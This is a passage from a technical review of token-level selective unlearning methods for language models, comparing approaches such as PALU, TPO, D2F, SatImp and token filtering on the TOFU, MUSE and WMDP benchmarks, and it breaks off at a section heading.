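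The soft weight may have done better in this comparison because it fades as the model forgets, rather than because it is soft. The weight $p^\beta$ shrinks as the answer's tokens become less likely, while a mask that selects a fixed share of tokens keeps applying the full forget loss to them even after the model has forgotten the whole answer.

Hard masks can do well when the labels are good. In tests by Yüce and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B, a hard mask of GPT labels did much better than ATWU's learned soft weights with the same saturated loss. But the soft weights also matched the targets less accurately than the GPT labels did, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softness either. Wu and Zhou used the same scores for hard and soft selection and found hard selection slightly more reliable. Soft weights are perhaps most useful when the labels may be bad, because a hard mask applies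 no forget loss to a target it misses.

The exponent $\beta$ controls how sharply a soft weight separates tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 1.8 times the weight of a token at 0.5 when $\beta = 1$, and 19 times the weight when $\beta = 5$. Yang and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ preserved more of the retained answers and removed less of the forget set, for both the saturation and the importance weight. But a larger $\beta$ also shrinks every weight, so part of this effect may come from a weaker forget loss. Testing $\beta$ with weights that always average 1, like those of Koh and colleagues, would separate the effect of sharpness from that of a weaker loss.

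Yang and colleagues also varied how many tokens share a weight, assigning one to each token, each group of tokens with similar weights, each answer, or each training batch. For the saturation weight, finer division gave a better balance, and weights for whole answers or batches clearly reduced forgetting. A model that has lost only the mother's profession already assigns a low probability to the whole Montenegro answer, so a weight for the whole answer shrinks before the model has forgotten "Optometrist". For the importance weight, finer division protected retained answers but made the model forget less.

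### How much of a span to suppress

Selective Unlearning, the method in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, widens its selection by two tokens on each side, because preliminary experiments suggested that this helps to remove the whole phrase. A single selected token becomes a window of five, which is useful if the selected token is only one piece of a name. The widening also covers a lot of ordinary text, since an isolated target of four tokens grows to eight.

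The published pseudocode doesn't produce exactly this window. It adds all four neighbours to a list, but removes every unselected token when the loop reaches it. As written, it keeps the neighbours before an isolated target and deletes the ones after it. If the method selected only "Opt", the forget loss would apply to "was an Opt" and skip "ometrist", which the window was meant to add. The program that produced the results may differ.

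Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU), the method in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, applies its forget loss to only the first three tokens of each marked span and applies no loss to the rest of the span. The reasoning is that a model writes from left to right, so if it never writes "Opt", it won't go on to write "ometrist". Suppressing the later tokens would then do more damage to the model without preventing anything further. For ordinary tokens, PALU penalises any departure from the original model's predictions.

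The forget loss also differs from gradient ascent. At each selected position $t$, it takes the $K$ vocabulary tokens with the highest logits in the original model, a set $V_K$, and pulls their current logits $z_{t,v}$ towards a common value $c$:

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v\in V_K}(z_{t,v}-c)^2$$

The paper uses $K = 5{,}000$ and sets $c$ to the average of all the model's current logits. The loss is smallest when the leading candidates are equally likely, so the paper describes it as maximising local entropy.

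PALU flattens many logits because lowering only one promotes the runner-up. Suppose the model gives "Opt" a probability of 0.90 and "eye", as in "eye doctor", 0.08. If training removes only "Opt", "eye" rises to $0.08/0.10 = 0.80$, and the model's answer still reveals the profession. Gradient ascent can make this worse, because its gradient raises each competing logit in proportion to that token's probability. PALU lowers "eye" together with "Opt".

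PALU's loss also avoids gradient ascent's weak initial updates on memorised tokens. Its gradient on each logit is proportional to $z-c$, so it is largest when the model is most certain and shrinks as the logit approaches $c$. But a flat prediction would be a poor match for a retrained model's prediction. A retrained model would predict some profession, whereas a model that gives 5,000 tokens equal probability could continue with almost anything.

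On TOFU's 5% split, PALU gave Llama-2-7B a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.624, compared with 0.63 and 0.592 for NPO. The retrained model's utility was 0.627. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.92 and a utility of 0.616, compared with 0.63 and 0.601 for NPO. All four forget qualities are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the gain in utility is the more useful result.

PALU still over-forgets by another measure. A membership test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.14 on the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 on the one retrained without the forget data. Relative to comparable unseen text, the forget answers were much less probable under the unlearned model than under the retrained one.

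The paper tested the choice of the first three tokens by varying which tokens received the forget loss. Each cell lists forget quality, then utility.

| Tokens suppressed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Three random tokens | 0.11 / 0.603 | – |
| First token of each span | – | 0.25 / 0.569 |
| First three | 0.71 / 0.624 | 0.50 / 0.572 |
| First five | – | 0.58 / 0.572 |
| All | 0.63 / 0.609 | 0.58 / 0.567 |

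The random tokens did much worse, which is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The evidence for stopping after three is weak. With 200 questions, the test behind forget quality can produce only certain values, and 0.63 and 0.71 are adjacent ones, so a single question could account for the difference. On the 13B model, suppressing everything gave better forget quality than suppressing the first three tokens, with a difference in utility of only 0.005. Most target entities in TOFU have two to six tokens, so the first three cover at least half of most entities. A benchmark with longer secrets would be a better test of stopping after three.

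The main objection to suppressing only the first few tokens is that a user can supply them. One of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's invented books is called *Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity*. If PALU suppresses only the first three tokens of the title, the model might still complete it for someone who types "Artistic Authority:". Email addresses are a worse case because they often begin with the owner's name, so the forget loss would apply to the part that anyone could guess and miss the rest.

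The results don't rule this out. The closest measurement is exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the original text before them. On Llama-2-7B, this was 0.59 after PALU and 0.67 for the retrained model. But fewer than three in ten tokens in these answers belong to a target, so the average is a weak measure of how well the model predicts the later tokens of a secret. A direct test would supply the first three tokens of each span and check whether the model completes it.

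PALU probably saves little computation by limiting its forget loss to 5,000 vocabulary tokens. Its penalty on ordinary tokens still compares predictions over the entire vocabulary, and ordinary tokens make up more than 70% of the text. PALU reached its best forget quality in about half as many epochs as NPO, which is a more practical saving.

### Protecting the ordinary tokens

A hard mask doesn't fully protect ordinary tokens, as the 74% loss of utility under selective NPO showed. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues developed targeted preference optimization (TPO), which also trains the model on the ordinary words of the forget documents. If $G$ is the set of ordinary tokens in an answer, the preservation loss is

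$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\sum_{t\in G}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

For the Montenegro answer, one loss term raises the probability of "her mother worked as a" while another lowers the probability of "Waiter". The rest of the forget document therefore serves as retain data with exactly matching wording. Chang and Lee found that unlearning does the most damage to performance on questions with a sentence structure similar to the forget data's, and that such questions also make good retain data, which suggests why this should help.

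When Zhou and colleagues added the preservation loss to NPO, the loss on ordinary words stayed low and utility declined much more slowly, but it still declined. They attribute the remaining damage to NPO, because a model can reduce a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens. They therefore replaced NPO with a logit preference loss, which acts on the target tokens' own logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta d), \qquad d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-z_i\right)$$

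Here $n$ is the number of target tokens in the answer, $z_i$ is the current logit of one of them, $z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its logit before unlearning, and $d$ is the average drop from $z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $z_i$ over the target tokens. The push on each target logit is $\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta d}}$. The next table shows this push for a single target token that starts at probability 0.99, while all other logits stay the same. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ for NPO and $\beta = 0.32$ for the logit preference loss, as Zhou and colleagues did for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split.

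| Drop in logit | Probability | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO | Push under logit preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.0000002 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.003 |

NPO barely suppresses a memorised token at the start of training and suppresses it most strongly when it is almost forgotten, whereas the logit preference loss does the reverse. This difference in timing may explain the improvement at least as well as the effect on other logits that Zhou and colleagues emphasise.

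A model could satisfy the loss without forgetting anything, because lowering every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount doesn't change any probability. The good forget-quality scores suggest that this didn't happen on TOFU. PALU avoids the problem by measuring logits against their current average. Another weakness is that the brake depends on the average drop, so a very large drop for "Opt" reduces the pressure on "Wait".

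The table below compares TPO with NPO on TOFU's 5% split. Each cell shows forget quality, then utility. Before unlearning, utility was 0.76 for Llama-2-7B and 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, all words | 0.96 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.00 |
| NPO, target words | 0.96 / 0.21 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| TPO | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| NPO, all words, with retain loss | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.60 |
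| NPO, target words, with retain loss | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.44 |
| TPO with retain loss | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.61 |

Without a retain loss, TPO kept most of the utility that NPO lost, and on Llama-2-7B it did so at the same forget quality. This matters to developers who have no suitable retain set. With a retain loss, TPO's lead was smaller. Zhou and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for TPO on each model and split but left it at the default for NPO, which favours TPO.

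TPO had no clear lead over NPO when the PALU paper tuned the learning rate and the balance of losses for every method. On Llama-2-7B, both had a forget quality of 0.63, with a utility of 0.586 for TPO and 0.592 for NPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, TPO had slightly better forget quality and slightly lower utility than NPO. TPO may therefore improve little on well-tuned NPO when good retain data are available.

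Training on ordinary tokens also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If an annotator misses a phone number, a hard mask leaves it as well memorised as before, whereas the preservation loss trains the model to predict it even better.

Prose creates a similar conflict, because the ordinary words of a novel are part of the text the model should no longer recite. On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues tried only weights between 0 and 0.01 for the preservation loss, which nearly removes that loss.

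PALU's penalty is gentler than the preservation loss. If the model gives "respectable" a probability of 0.5, the preservation loss pushes it towards 1, while PALU's penalty holds it at 0.5. A retrained model would probably give it a much lower probability, since many other adjectives would fit. Both methods therefore preserve memorised wording that a retrained model wouldn't have. This is harmless if the aim is to forget a person's profession, but not if the aim is to forget the text itself.

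### Testing the labels and the loss together

Yüce and colleagues' experiment with oracle labels on TOFU shows that gradient ascent over-forgets even when the labels are accurate. Applying the forget loss to ordinary tokens, which work on selective unlearning often blames for over-forgetting, therefore can't be the only cause. The table splits each net score into the percentages of judged knowledge lost on the forget and retain sets.

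| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgotten | Retained knowledge lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Oracle labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Oracle labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| ATWU | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| ATWU | Saturated, weight also in the exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

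When oracle labels kept gradient ascent off the ordinary tokens, the model still lost 7.9% of its retained knowledge and forgot less than half of the target. Unless something limits it, gradient ascent keeps damaging the model after the target has been forgotten. A method can therefore over-forget even when it has chosen the right tokens, so poor utility alone isn't evidence of poor selection.

Yüce and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the joint design of the token weights and the loss. Their results support this better than they support ranking one above the other. Adding the saturated loss to the oracle labels gained 46.7 points, and adding the labels to the saturated loss gained 44.7. Neither the labels nor the loss did well alone.

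Combining labels with saturation raised the share forgotten by more than 40 points but reduced the loss of knowledge meant to be retained by only about four. This is plausible because an automated search set the strength of each method. When a step of unlearning does less harm, the search can select stronger unlearning before the damage outweighs the benefit. Better token selection may therefore lead to more forgetting, even if its purpose was to protect other knowledge.

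The last two rows show how much a small change to the loss can matter. The formula implies that putting the weight into the exponent strengthens the updates for tokens whose weight is still uncertain, although Yüce and colleagues say it weakens them. For a token with $p = 0.5$ and $w = 0.5$, and with $\beta = 7$, the factor rises from $p^\beta = 0.008$ to $p^{\beta w} = 0.088$. This fits the results, in which both forgetting and damage increased.

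The gap between about 40 and 86 is too large to be noise, even in single runs, but each part's contribution to it could differ on other models or with longer documents.

### What the model says instead

A forget loss that lowers the probability of "Opt" after "her father was an" doesn't specify what the model should output instead. The model may name another profession, produce broken text or change the subject. Weighting all tokens equally can also train a model away from a good reply. Some forget answers in TOFU state that no information is available, for example about which authors an invented writer admires. Gradient ascent on such an answer makes the model less likely to give that kind of reply.

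Cong and colleagues choose the replacement before training. Their method, Decouple to Forget (D2F), prompts a language model to rewrite only the marked spans. A replacement must have the same type and role as the original, without closely paraphrasing it or adding new facts. A book title becomes "a well-known title in the genre", because training on an invented title would teach the model something false. An email address becomes a mention of public communication channels. The results can be awkward. One new answer gives the author's full name as "a private individual".

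D2F then trains the model to prefer the edited answer $A^+$ to the original $A^-$. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(A^+\mid Q) - \log p_\theta(A^-\mid Q)\big)$$

with extra weight on the replaced spans in both answers. The loss falls when the replacement becomes more likely or the secret less likely. Wording that the two answers share contributes about equally to both terms, so most of it cancels. Two further terms hold the model to its old behaviour on retained text.

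Cong and colleagues also trained models on answers in which "[REDACTED]" replaced each marked span, to test whether the replacement text matters. All runs used TOFU's 10% split.

| Training | Target knowledge forgotten | Retained knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on redacted answers | 63% | 90% |
| Preference for redacted answers | 81% | 86% |
| D2F | 89% | 92% |
| D2F without extra weight on the spans | 72% | 93% |

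Training with preference pairs helped more than changing the replacement text. The preference loss directly lowers the probability of the secret, which ordinary training on redacted answers does not do. D2F's written replacements did better than the redaction label on both measures. But without the extra weight on the spans, D2F forgot less than preference training with redacted answers, so the span weights may account for more of its success than the wording.

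D2F's clearest advantage is the quality of its answers. On forget questions, its replies scored 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and 4.2 for relevance, compared with 2.9 and 2.1 for Selective Unlearning, which also forgot less.

Cong and colleagues argue that suppressing tokens leaves a fact recoverable through paraphrases and related details. This is a real risk, and it explains why weighted gradient ascent did much worse on reworded questions than on extraction strength. But ATWU also only suppresses tokens, and it removed most of the judged knowledge, even with reworded questions included. Token suppression can therefore carry over to other wordings if the weights and loss work well together.

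A developer may prefer the model to say that it doesn't know. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, train this reply separately from the forgetting, in models that take images as well as text. To forget that a photograph shows an invented person called Jasper Norwood, they apply NPO to each token of the name and to nothing else in the answer:

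$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{span}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{t\in S}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $S$ contains the positions of the name's tokens, and $x$ includes the photograph and the question. The sum slows unlearning for each token separately, so forgetting "Jasper" doesn't reduce the pressure to forget "Norwood".

To teach the refusal, they use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions:

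1. The model being unlearned writes its own answer to a forget question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives a prompt stating that the information is unavailable, and predicts each next token of that answer.
3. The program removes the target tokens from the frozen copy's predictions and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The model being unlearned learns to match these predictions.

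The third step is needed because the frozen copy can still produce the name. If the written answer already contains "Jasper", the copy tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions, and imitating it would teach the model the name again. The program always removes the first token of a name, but it removes later tokens only when the text so far matches the beginning of the name, to avoid blocking unrelated words.

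This tendency to complete a partial answer also supports the objection to PALU. Chen and colleagues tested their own method by starting the model's reply with the target answer, and the model revealed no more than before. But their forget loss covers every token of the span, so this result doesn't show that suppressing only the first few tokens would be enough.

An experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, removed each part of the method in turn. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so random guessing would get 25% of them right. A language model scored the refusals out of 5.

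| Version | Forget accuracy | Forget accuracy, refusal not allowed | Refusal quality | Retain accuracy | Retain questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | – | – | 59.8% | – |
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.4 | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| Without span loss | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.1 | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Without refusal training | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.1 | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Without removing target tokens | 16.7% | 21.7% | 4.5 | 57.0% | 0.4% |
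| Without retain training | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.0 | 2.2% | 100.0% |

Without the span loss, the model refused politely but still picked the right answer half the time when it had to choose. Refusal training alone therefore hid much of the knowledge rather than removing it. Accuracy was even higher, at 58.3%, with the span loss but without refusal training, although Chen and colleagues present the span loss as the part that removes knowledge. Forgetting in this experiment depended on both parts together, so the paper's division into one part for knowledge and one for behaviour is too simple.

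Accuracy well below the 25% expected by chance can also leak the answer, because if a model consistently ranks the correct option last, an attacker can pick that one. The full method's 15.8% is low enough to raise this concern, but Chen and colleagues checked all four ranks and found the correct option last 24% of the time, so picking the lowest-ranked option would work no better than guessing.

The forgetting transferred only partly to the benchmark's separate test questions. Unlearning reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on them from 61% to 40%, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B's from 49% to 7.5%.

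## Books, news and hazardous science texts

Most of the evidence so far comes from TOFU, where a question identifies the information to remove and the answer is a sentence or two long. A developer who has to remove a novel, a news archive or a body of hazardous research has no such question, and the target is spread through the text. MUSE tests this case with news and novels, and WMDP tests it with science. ATWU had the best net score on TOFU but is not yet part of this comparison, because Yüce and colleagues tested it on TOFU and RWKU, whose forget documents are short answers and paragraphs.

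### News and novels

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* applied Selective Unlearning to MUSE's BBC articles. The n-gram assistants counted five-token sequences here instead of three-token ones. The table's scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The retrained model's row comes from Zhou and colleagues, who started from a model with the same scores.

| Method | Reciting forget articles | Questions on forget articles | Questions on retained articles |
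|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56 | 64 | 55 |
| Retrained model | 20 | 32 | 55 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty for changed predictions | 17 | 34 | 26 |
| NPO + penalty for changed predictions | 17 | 33 | 25 |
| NPO + retain training | 35 | 37 | 30 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Selective Unlearning, neural | 3 | 0 | 19 |

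The fairest comparison is again with gradient ascent plus retain training. Selection raised retained knowledge from 17 to 20, recovering 3 of the 38 points that gradient ascent removed. Three of the earlier methods retained more knowledge than Selective Unlearning, although the paper concludes that Selective Unlearning preserves more than the earlier methods.

Those three also forgot less, which isn't necessarily a fault, because a retrained model can still answer some questions about the forget articles, presumably from other articles and general knowledge. The two methods with a penalty for changed predictions came within three points of the retrained model on both forget scores and kept more retained knowledge than Selective Unlearning. If the goal is to match a retrained model, these two methods, which treat all tokens alike, did better here than Selective Unlearning on every score.

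Zhou and colleagues tested targeted preference optimization (TPO) on both MUSE tasks, using DistilBERT to mark the target words. All the methods in the next table include a retain loss.

| Method | News, reciting | News, forget questions | News, retain questions | Books, reciting | Books, forget questions | Books, retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
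| Retrained model | 19.8 | 31.7 | 55.3 | 13.9 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.9 | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

On news, TPO left the score for forget questions at 54.7, far above the retrained model's 31.7. It closed about three-quarters of the gap to the retrained model on recitation but only 28% of the gap on questions. One would expect the reverse from a method that concentrates on content words. One possible reason is that the words DistilBERT can't predict are often not the facts the questions ask about. Another is that training on an article's wording carries over poorly to questions about it. The pattern is sharper with NPO, whose model could no longer recite anything but still scored 45.0 on the questions.

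TPO came closest to the ideal PrivLeak score on news, with −6, compared with 110 for NPO and −97 for SimNPO. On books, however, its retained-knowledge score was 12 points lower than that of SimNPO, which doesn't select tokens. These methods differ in their losses as well as their token weights, so the comparison can't show how much DistilBERT's mask contributed.

Without a retain loss, every gradient-ascent and preference method Zhou and colleagues tested lost nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep on both tasks. The best score was 1.2, for SimNPO on books, and TPO scored 0. On TOFU, TPO kept most of its utility without a retain loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of MUSE's forget sets. For TPO, another likely cause is that they nearly turned off its preservation loss for this benchmark.

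Yang and colleagues also ran NPO without a retain loss on the books, but their model didn't collapse, scoring 62.0 on retained knowledge. It scored 31.9 on the forget questions, close to the retrained model, but still reproduced too much of the text (34.3). They saved the model after each of ten epochs and mainly used PrivLeak to choose which version to report, so the difference may partly come from when training stopped.

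The paper's own method, SatImp, kept 37.9 points on books and 36.1 on news with a retain loss. Weighted gradient ascent kept 36.7 and 35.5, and plain gradient ascent kept 8.9 and 0. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from giving less weight to tokens already forgotten, and the importance factor added about a point. Both weighted methods reduced the score on forget questions to 0, again well below a retrained model's score.

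*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also focuses on when to stop. Its method suppresses a token only while that token remains much more likely than its leading alternatives combined. The paper reports competitive results on TOFU and both MUSE tasks in much less running time.

### Selecting tokens in a 175,000-word document

In a book of more than 200,000 tokens, TokenUnlearn's default of 20% would select more than 40,000, far too many to check by hand.

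A developer also has to cut the book into pieces for training. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length that *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* used for news, one book becomes nearly 200 pieces. ETW gives the tokens of each answer an average weight of 1, and TokenUnlearn selects the top fifth of each answer. If a developer applied either rule to each piece separately, a page of stock dialogue would get as much forgetting as a page that the model can recite. ATWU's budget covers the whole forget set, so it could in principle give more weight to the page that the model can recite.

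A character's name may appear thousands of times in a novel, and mentions after the first on a page are usually easy to predict, so DistilBERT would label many of them ordinary. If the name were a secret, unlearning would then skip most of its mentions. Skipping them may be right for *Harry Potter*, because the books task requires the model to keep what it knows about the subject, according to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026).

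### Hazardous science

Yang and colleagues tested SatImp on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, first with the forget loss alone and then with a retain loss. The figures in the table are accuracies on four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Biology, no retain loss | MMLU, no retain loss | Biology, with retain loss | MMLU, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
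| Before unlearning | 64.6% | 58.5% | 64.6% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| NPO | 52.6% | 56.1% | 26.5% | 44.3% |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.7% | 29.6% | 25.9% | 48.1% |
| RMU | 24.8% | 31.9% | 34.9% | 55.2% |
| SatImp | 24.7% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 53.9% |

With the forget loss alone, SatImp removed the biology knowledge but lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 58.5% to 32.0%, not far above chance. Adding the retain loss brought it back to 53.9%, almost six points higher than weighted gradient ascent at the same biology accuracy. Favouring less predictable tokens therefore seems to help preserve general knowledge.

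Multiple-choice accuracy can't fall much below chance, 25%, however strongly a method unlearns. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that the probability of generating a harmful answer keeps falling after accuracy has reached chance. Two methods that both score 26% may therefore have unlearned by very different amounts. SatImp's weights never exceed 0.067, while those of weighted gradient ascent can reach 1, so SatImp may have preserved more of the model's other abilities simply because it made weaker updates.

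Koh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing methods at similar levels of general knowledge. They chose settings for each method that lowered the MMLU accuracy of a three-billion-parameter StableLM model from 45% to about 35%. Biology accuracy fell from 53% to 36.45% with ETW, 37.31% with NPO and 39.83% with plain gradient ascent. The model answered about 43 fewer of the 1,273 biology questions correctly after ETW than after gradient ascent.

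The named-entity mask also scored 36.45% on biology, and it did slightly better than ETW on cybersecurity. The standard entity types don't include genes or pathogens, so this mask probably didn't pick out the dangerous parts of the biology texts. Every model in the comparison had also lost about half of its above-chance performance on MMLU, which few developers would accept.

Wu and Zhou report the most consistent gains. They added TokenUnlearn's hard selection to four forget losses on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B, and measured biology accuracy, cybersecurity accuracy, MMLU and the quality of the model's conversation. All 32 scores improved. On average, biology accuracy fell by another 1.3 points and cybersecurity accuracy by another 2.8, while MMLU was 2.6 points higher. With soft weights, 7 of the 32 scores did not improve.

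Training on fewer tokens should alone have weakened the forgetting, so the choice of tokens probably helped, although there is no comparison with random tokens here either. It is less clear that the method chose the hazardous content. WMDP's texts come without questions, so Wu and Zhou masked the nouns in the passages instead and scored the tokens of the continuation. A term that the passage repeats would then show a large shift, as "Carmen" did in the TOFU answer. In a scientific text, the method may select the name of the subject more often than the finding or procedure that makes the text dangerous.

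### What multiple-choice accuracy can't measure

None of these results tests selection directly. WMDP's questions are separate from the forget documents, and its score depends only on which of four options the model prefers. A model could fail a question because it has lost a dangerous fact, the meaning of a technical term, or the ability to follow a long question. A mask that selects ordinary biological vocabulary could therefore score as well as one that selects only hazardous details. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the format doesn't evaluate fine-grained performance.

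MMLU detects some of this excess damage, but only in subjects the exam covers. WMDP also has no labels for target tokens, so nobody can calculate how well a mask matches them.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* gives a harmless example of how unlearning a correctly chosen token can still cause excess damage. Training that makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" also makes "Rome" less likely after "The capital of Italy is", about 75% as strongly. The model can lower the probability of "Paris" by losing the fact about France, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to write a noun after "is". A token weight determines where the loss applies, but not which of these changes occurs. If unlearning hazardous biology mostly damages general biological concepts in the same way, later training on harmless biology could bring the hazardous knowledge back.

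The research behind this example selects weights in the network instead of tokens in the text. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, call their rule Disruption Masking. For each of the model's parameters, it compares the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with a running average of the retain gradient $g_r$:

$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_u)=\mathrm{sign}(g_r)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

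The method applies an update only where it should also improve, or at least not harm, performance on the retain set. Most other methods let the forget loss damage that performance and rely on retain training to restore it. Sondej and colleagues argue that restoring it takes a lot of compute and is never complete, because the original training had already brought the weights close to their best values.

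They judged each method by how much knowledge stayed out of reach after an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget texts again. In their biology experiments, they rejected any run that lowered MMLU by more than one percentage point. Almost all of the hundreds of variants they tried raised the forget loss, but the attacker's fine-tuning usually restored the knowledge at once. The complete method did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method built to resist such attacks, and Disruption Masking accounted for most of the gain.

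The biology scores still fell less than the researchers had hoped. In the discussion below the progress report, one of them blames insufficient selectivity and the small overlap between the forget texts, which covered general molecular biology, and WMDP's questions. With a later technique and a more targeted forget set, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with very little damage to general text. For hazardous knowledge, choosing the right documents may therefore matter as much as choosing tokens within them. Sondej and colleagues also recommend studying the forget loss token by token, to make it high on all the unwanted tokens rather than extreme on a few. A saturating weight serves the same purpose.

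### Filtering tokens before training

The evidence for token selection is much stronger when a developer removes the unwanted tokens before the model trains on them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from scratch on educational web pages and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because models of this size know too little about those subjects to be tested on them.

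They labelled the tokens in three stages:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, processed sample texts through Gemma 2 9B. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, which left 600.
2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
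3. A much smaller classifier learned from these labels and marked the full training data. It read the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

The classifier disagreed with the automatic labels on about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford then filtered the marked tokens in two ways. Loss masking let the model read the tokens but did not train it to predict them. Removal also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model could not read them.

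They first compared token filtering with removing whole documents on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered text from 3% to 50%. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the table gives two results for the largest. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The last column gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to restore the knowledge, relative to the amount needed for a model that had unlearned it with RMU.

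| Filter | Compute slowdown on medicine | Text needed to relearn, RMU = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | about 30× | 1.5 |
| Tokens, loss masking | – | 3 |
| Tokens, removal | over 7,000× | 13 |

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to require extending the measured curve to models smaller than any that were trained. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. Other results also support the advantage over document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and they did worse than the document-filtered model on one of these exams and on MMLU's medical questions. Scores on retained subjects were about equal, although token filtering slightly reduced performance on biology.

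This filtering happens before learning, so the size of its benefit may not carry over to unlearning. A filter that marks "her mother" by mistake removes one example of a phrase that the model will see many more times. A forget loss on the same phrase makes it less likely, and the damage can spread through the shared parameters. If a filter misses one mention of a fact, the model may still have too few examples to learn it, whereas an unlearning method starts with a model that already knows the fact.

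The filter also selects tokens by subject, not by the particular secret to be forgotten. A medical classifier would probably mark "Optometrist" in every biography, including those a model should remember, and would not mark "Waiter" in Carmen Montenegro's. Rathi and Radford add that the classifier finds tokens about medicine, which aren't always the tokens that teach medical skills. Larger models might also learn from the few examples the filter misses. Applying the filter to an existing model requires retraining it, which unlearning tries to avoid.

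The labelling method could still be useful for unlearning long texts on a known subject. The final classifier has only 224 million parameters in each reading direction, so a developer could run it locally on books or scientific papers. It may not need detailed labels. When Rathi and Radford trained smaller classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. Random labelling errors did much more harm, but a developer could compensate by marking more text and training a larger model. Marking more text would be riskier in unlearning, because the model would be trained against every extra ordinary token.

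## Measuring selective forgetting and comparing the methods

A selective unlearning method has to find the right tokens, remove the information they carry, and leave everything else intact. Each task needs its own measurement because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a method can choose the right tokens but remove little of the information, or remove the information but also damage the model's fluency.

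### Did the method find the right tokens?

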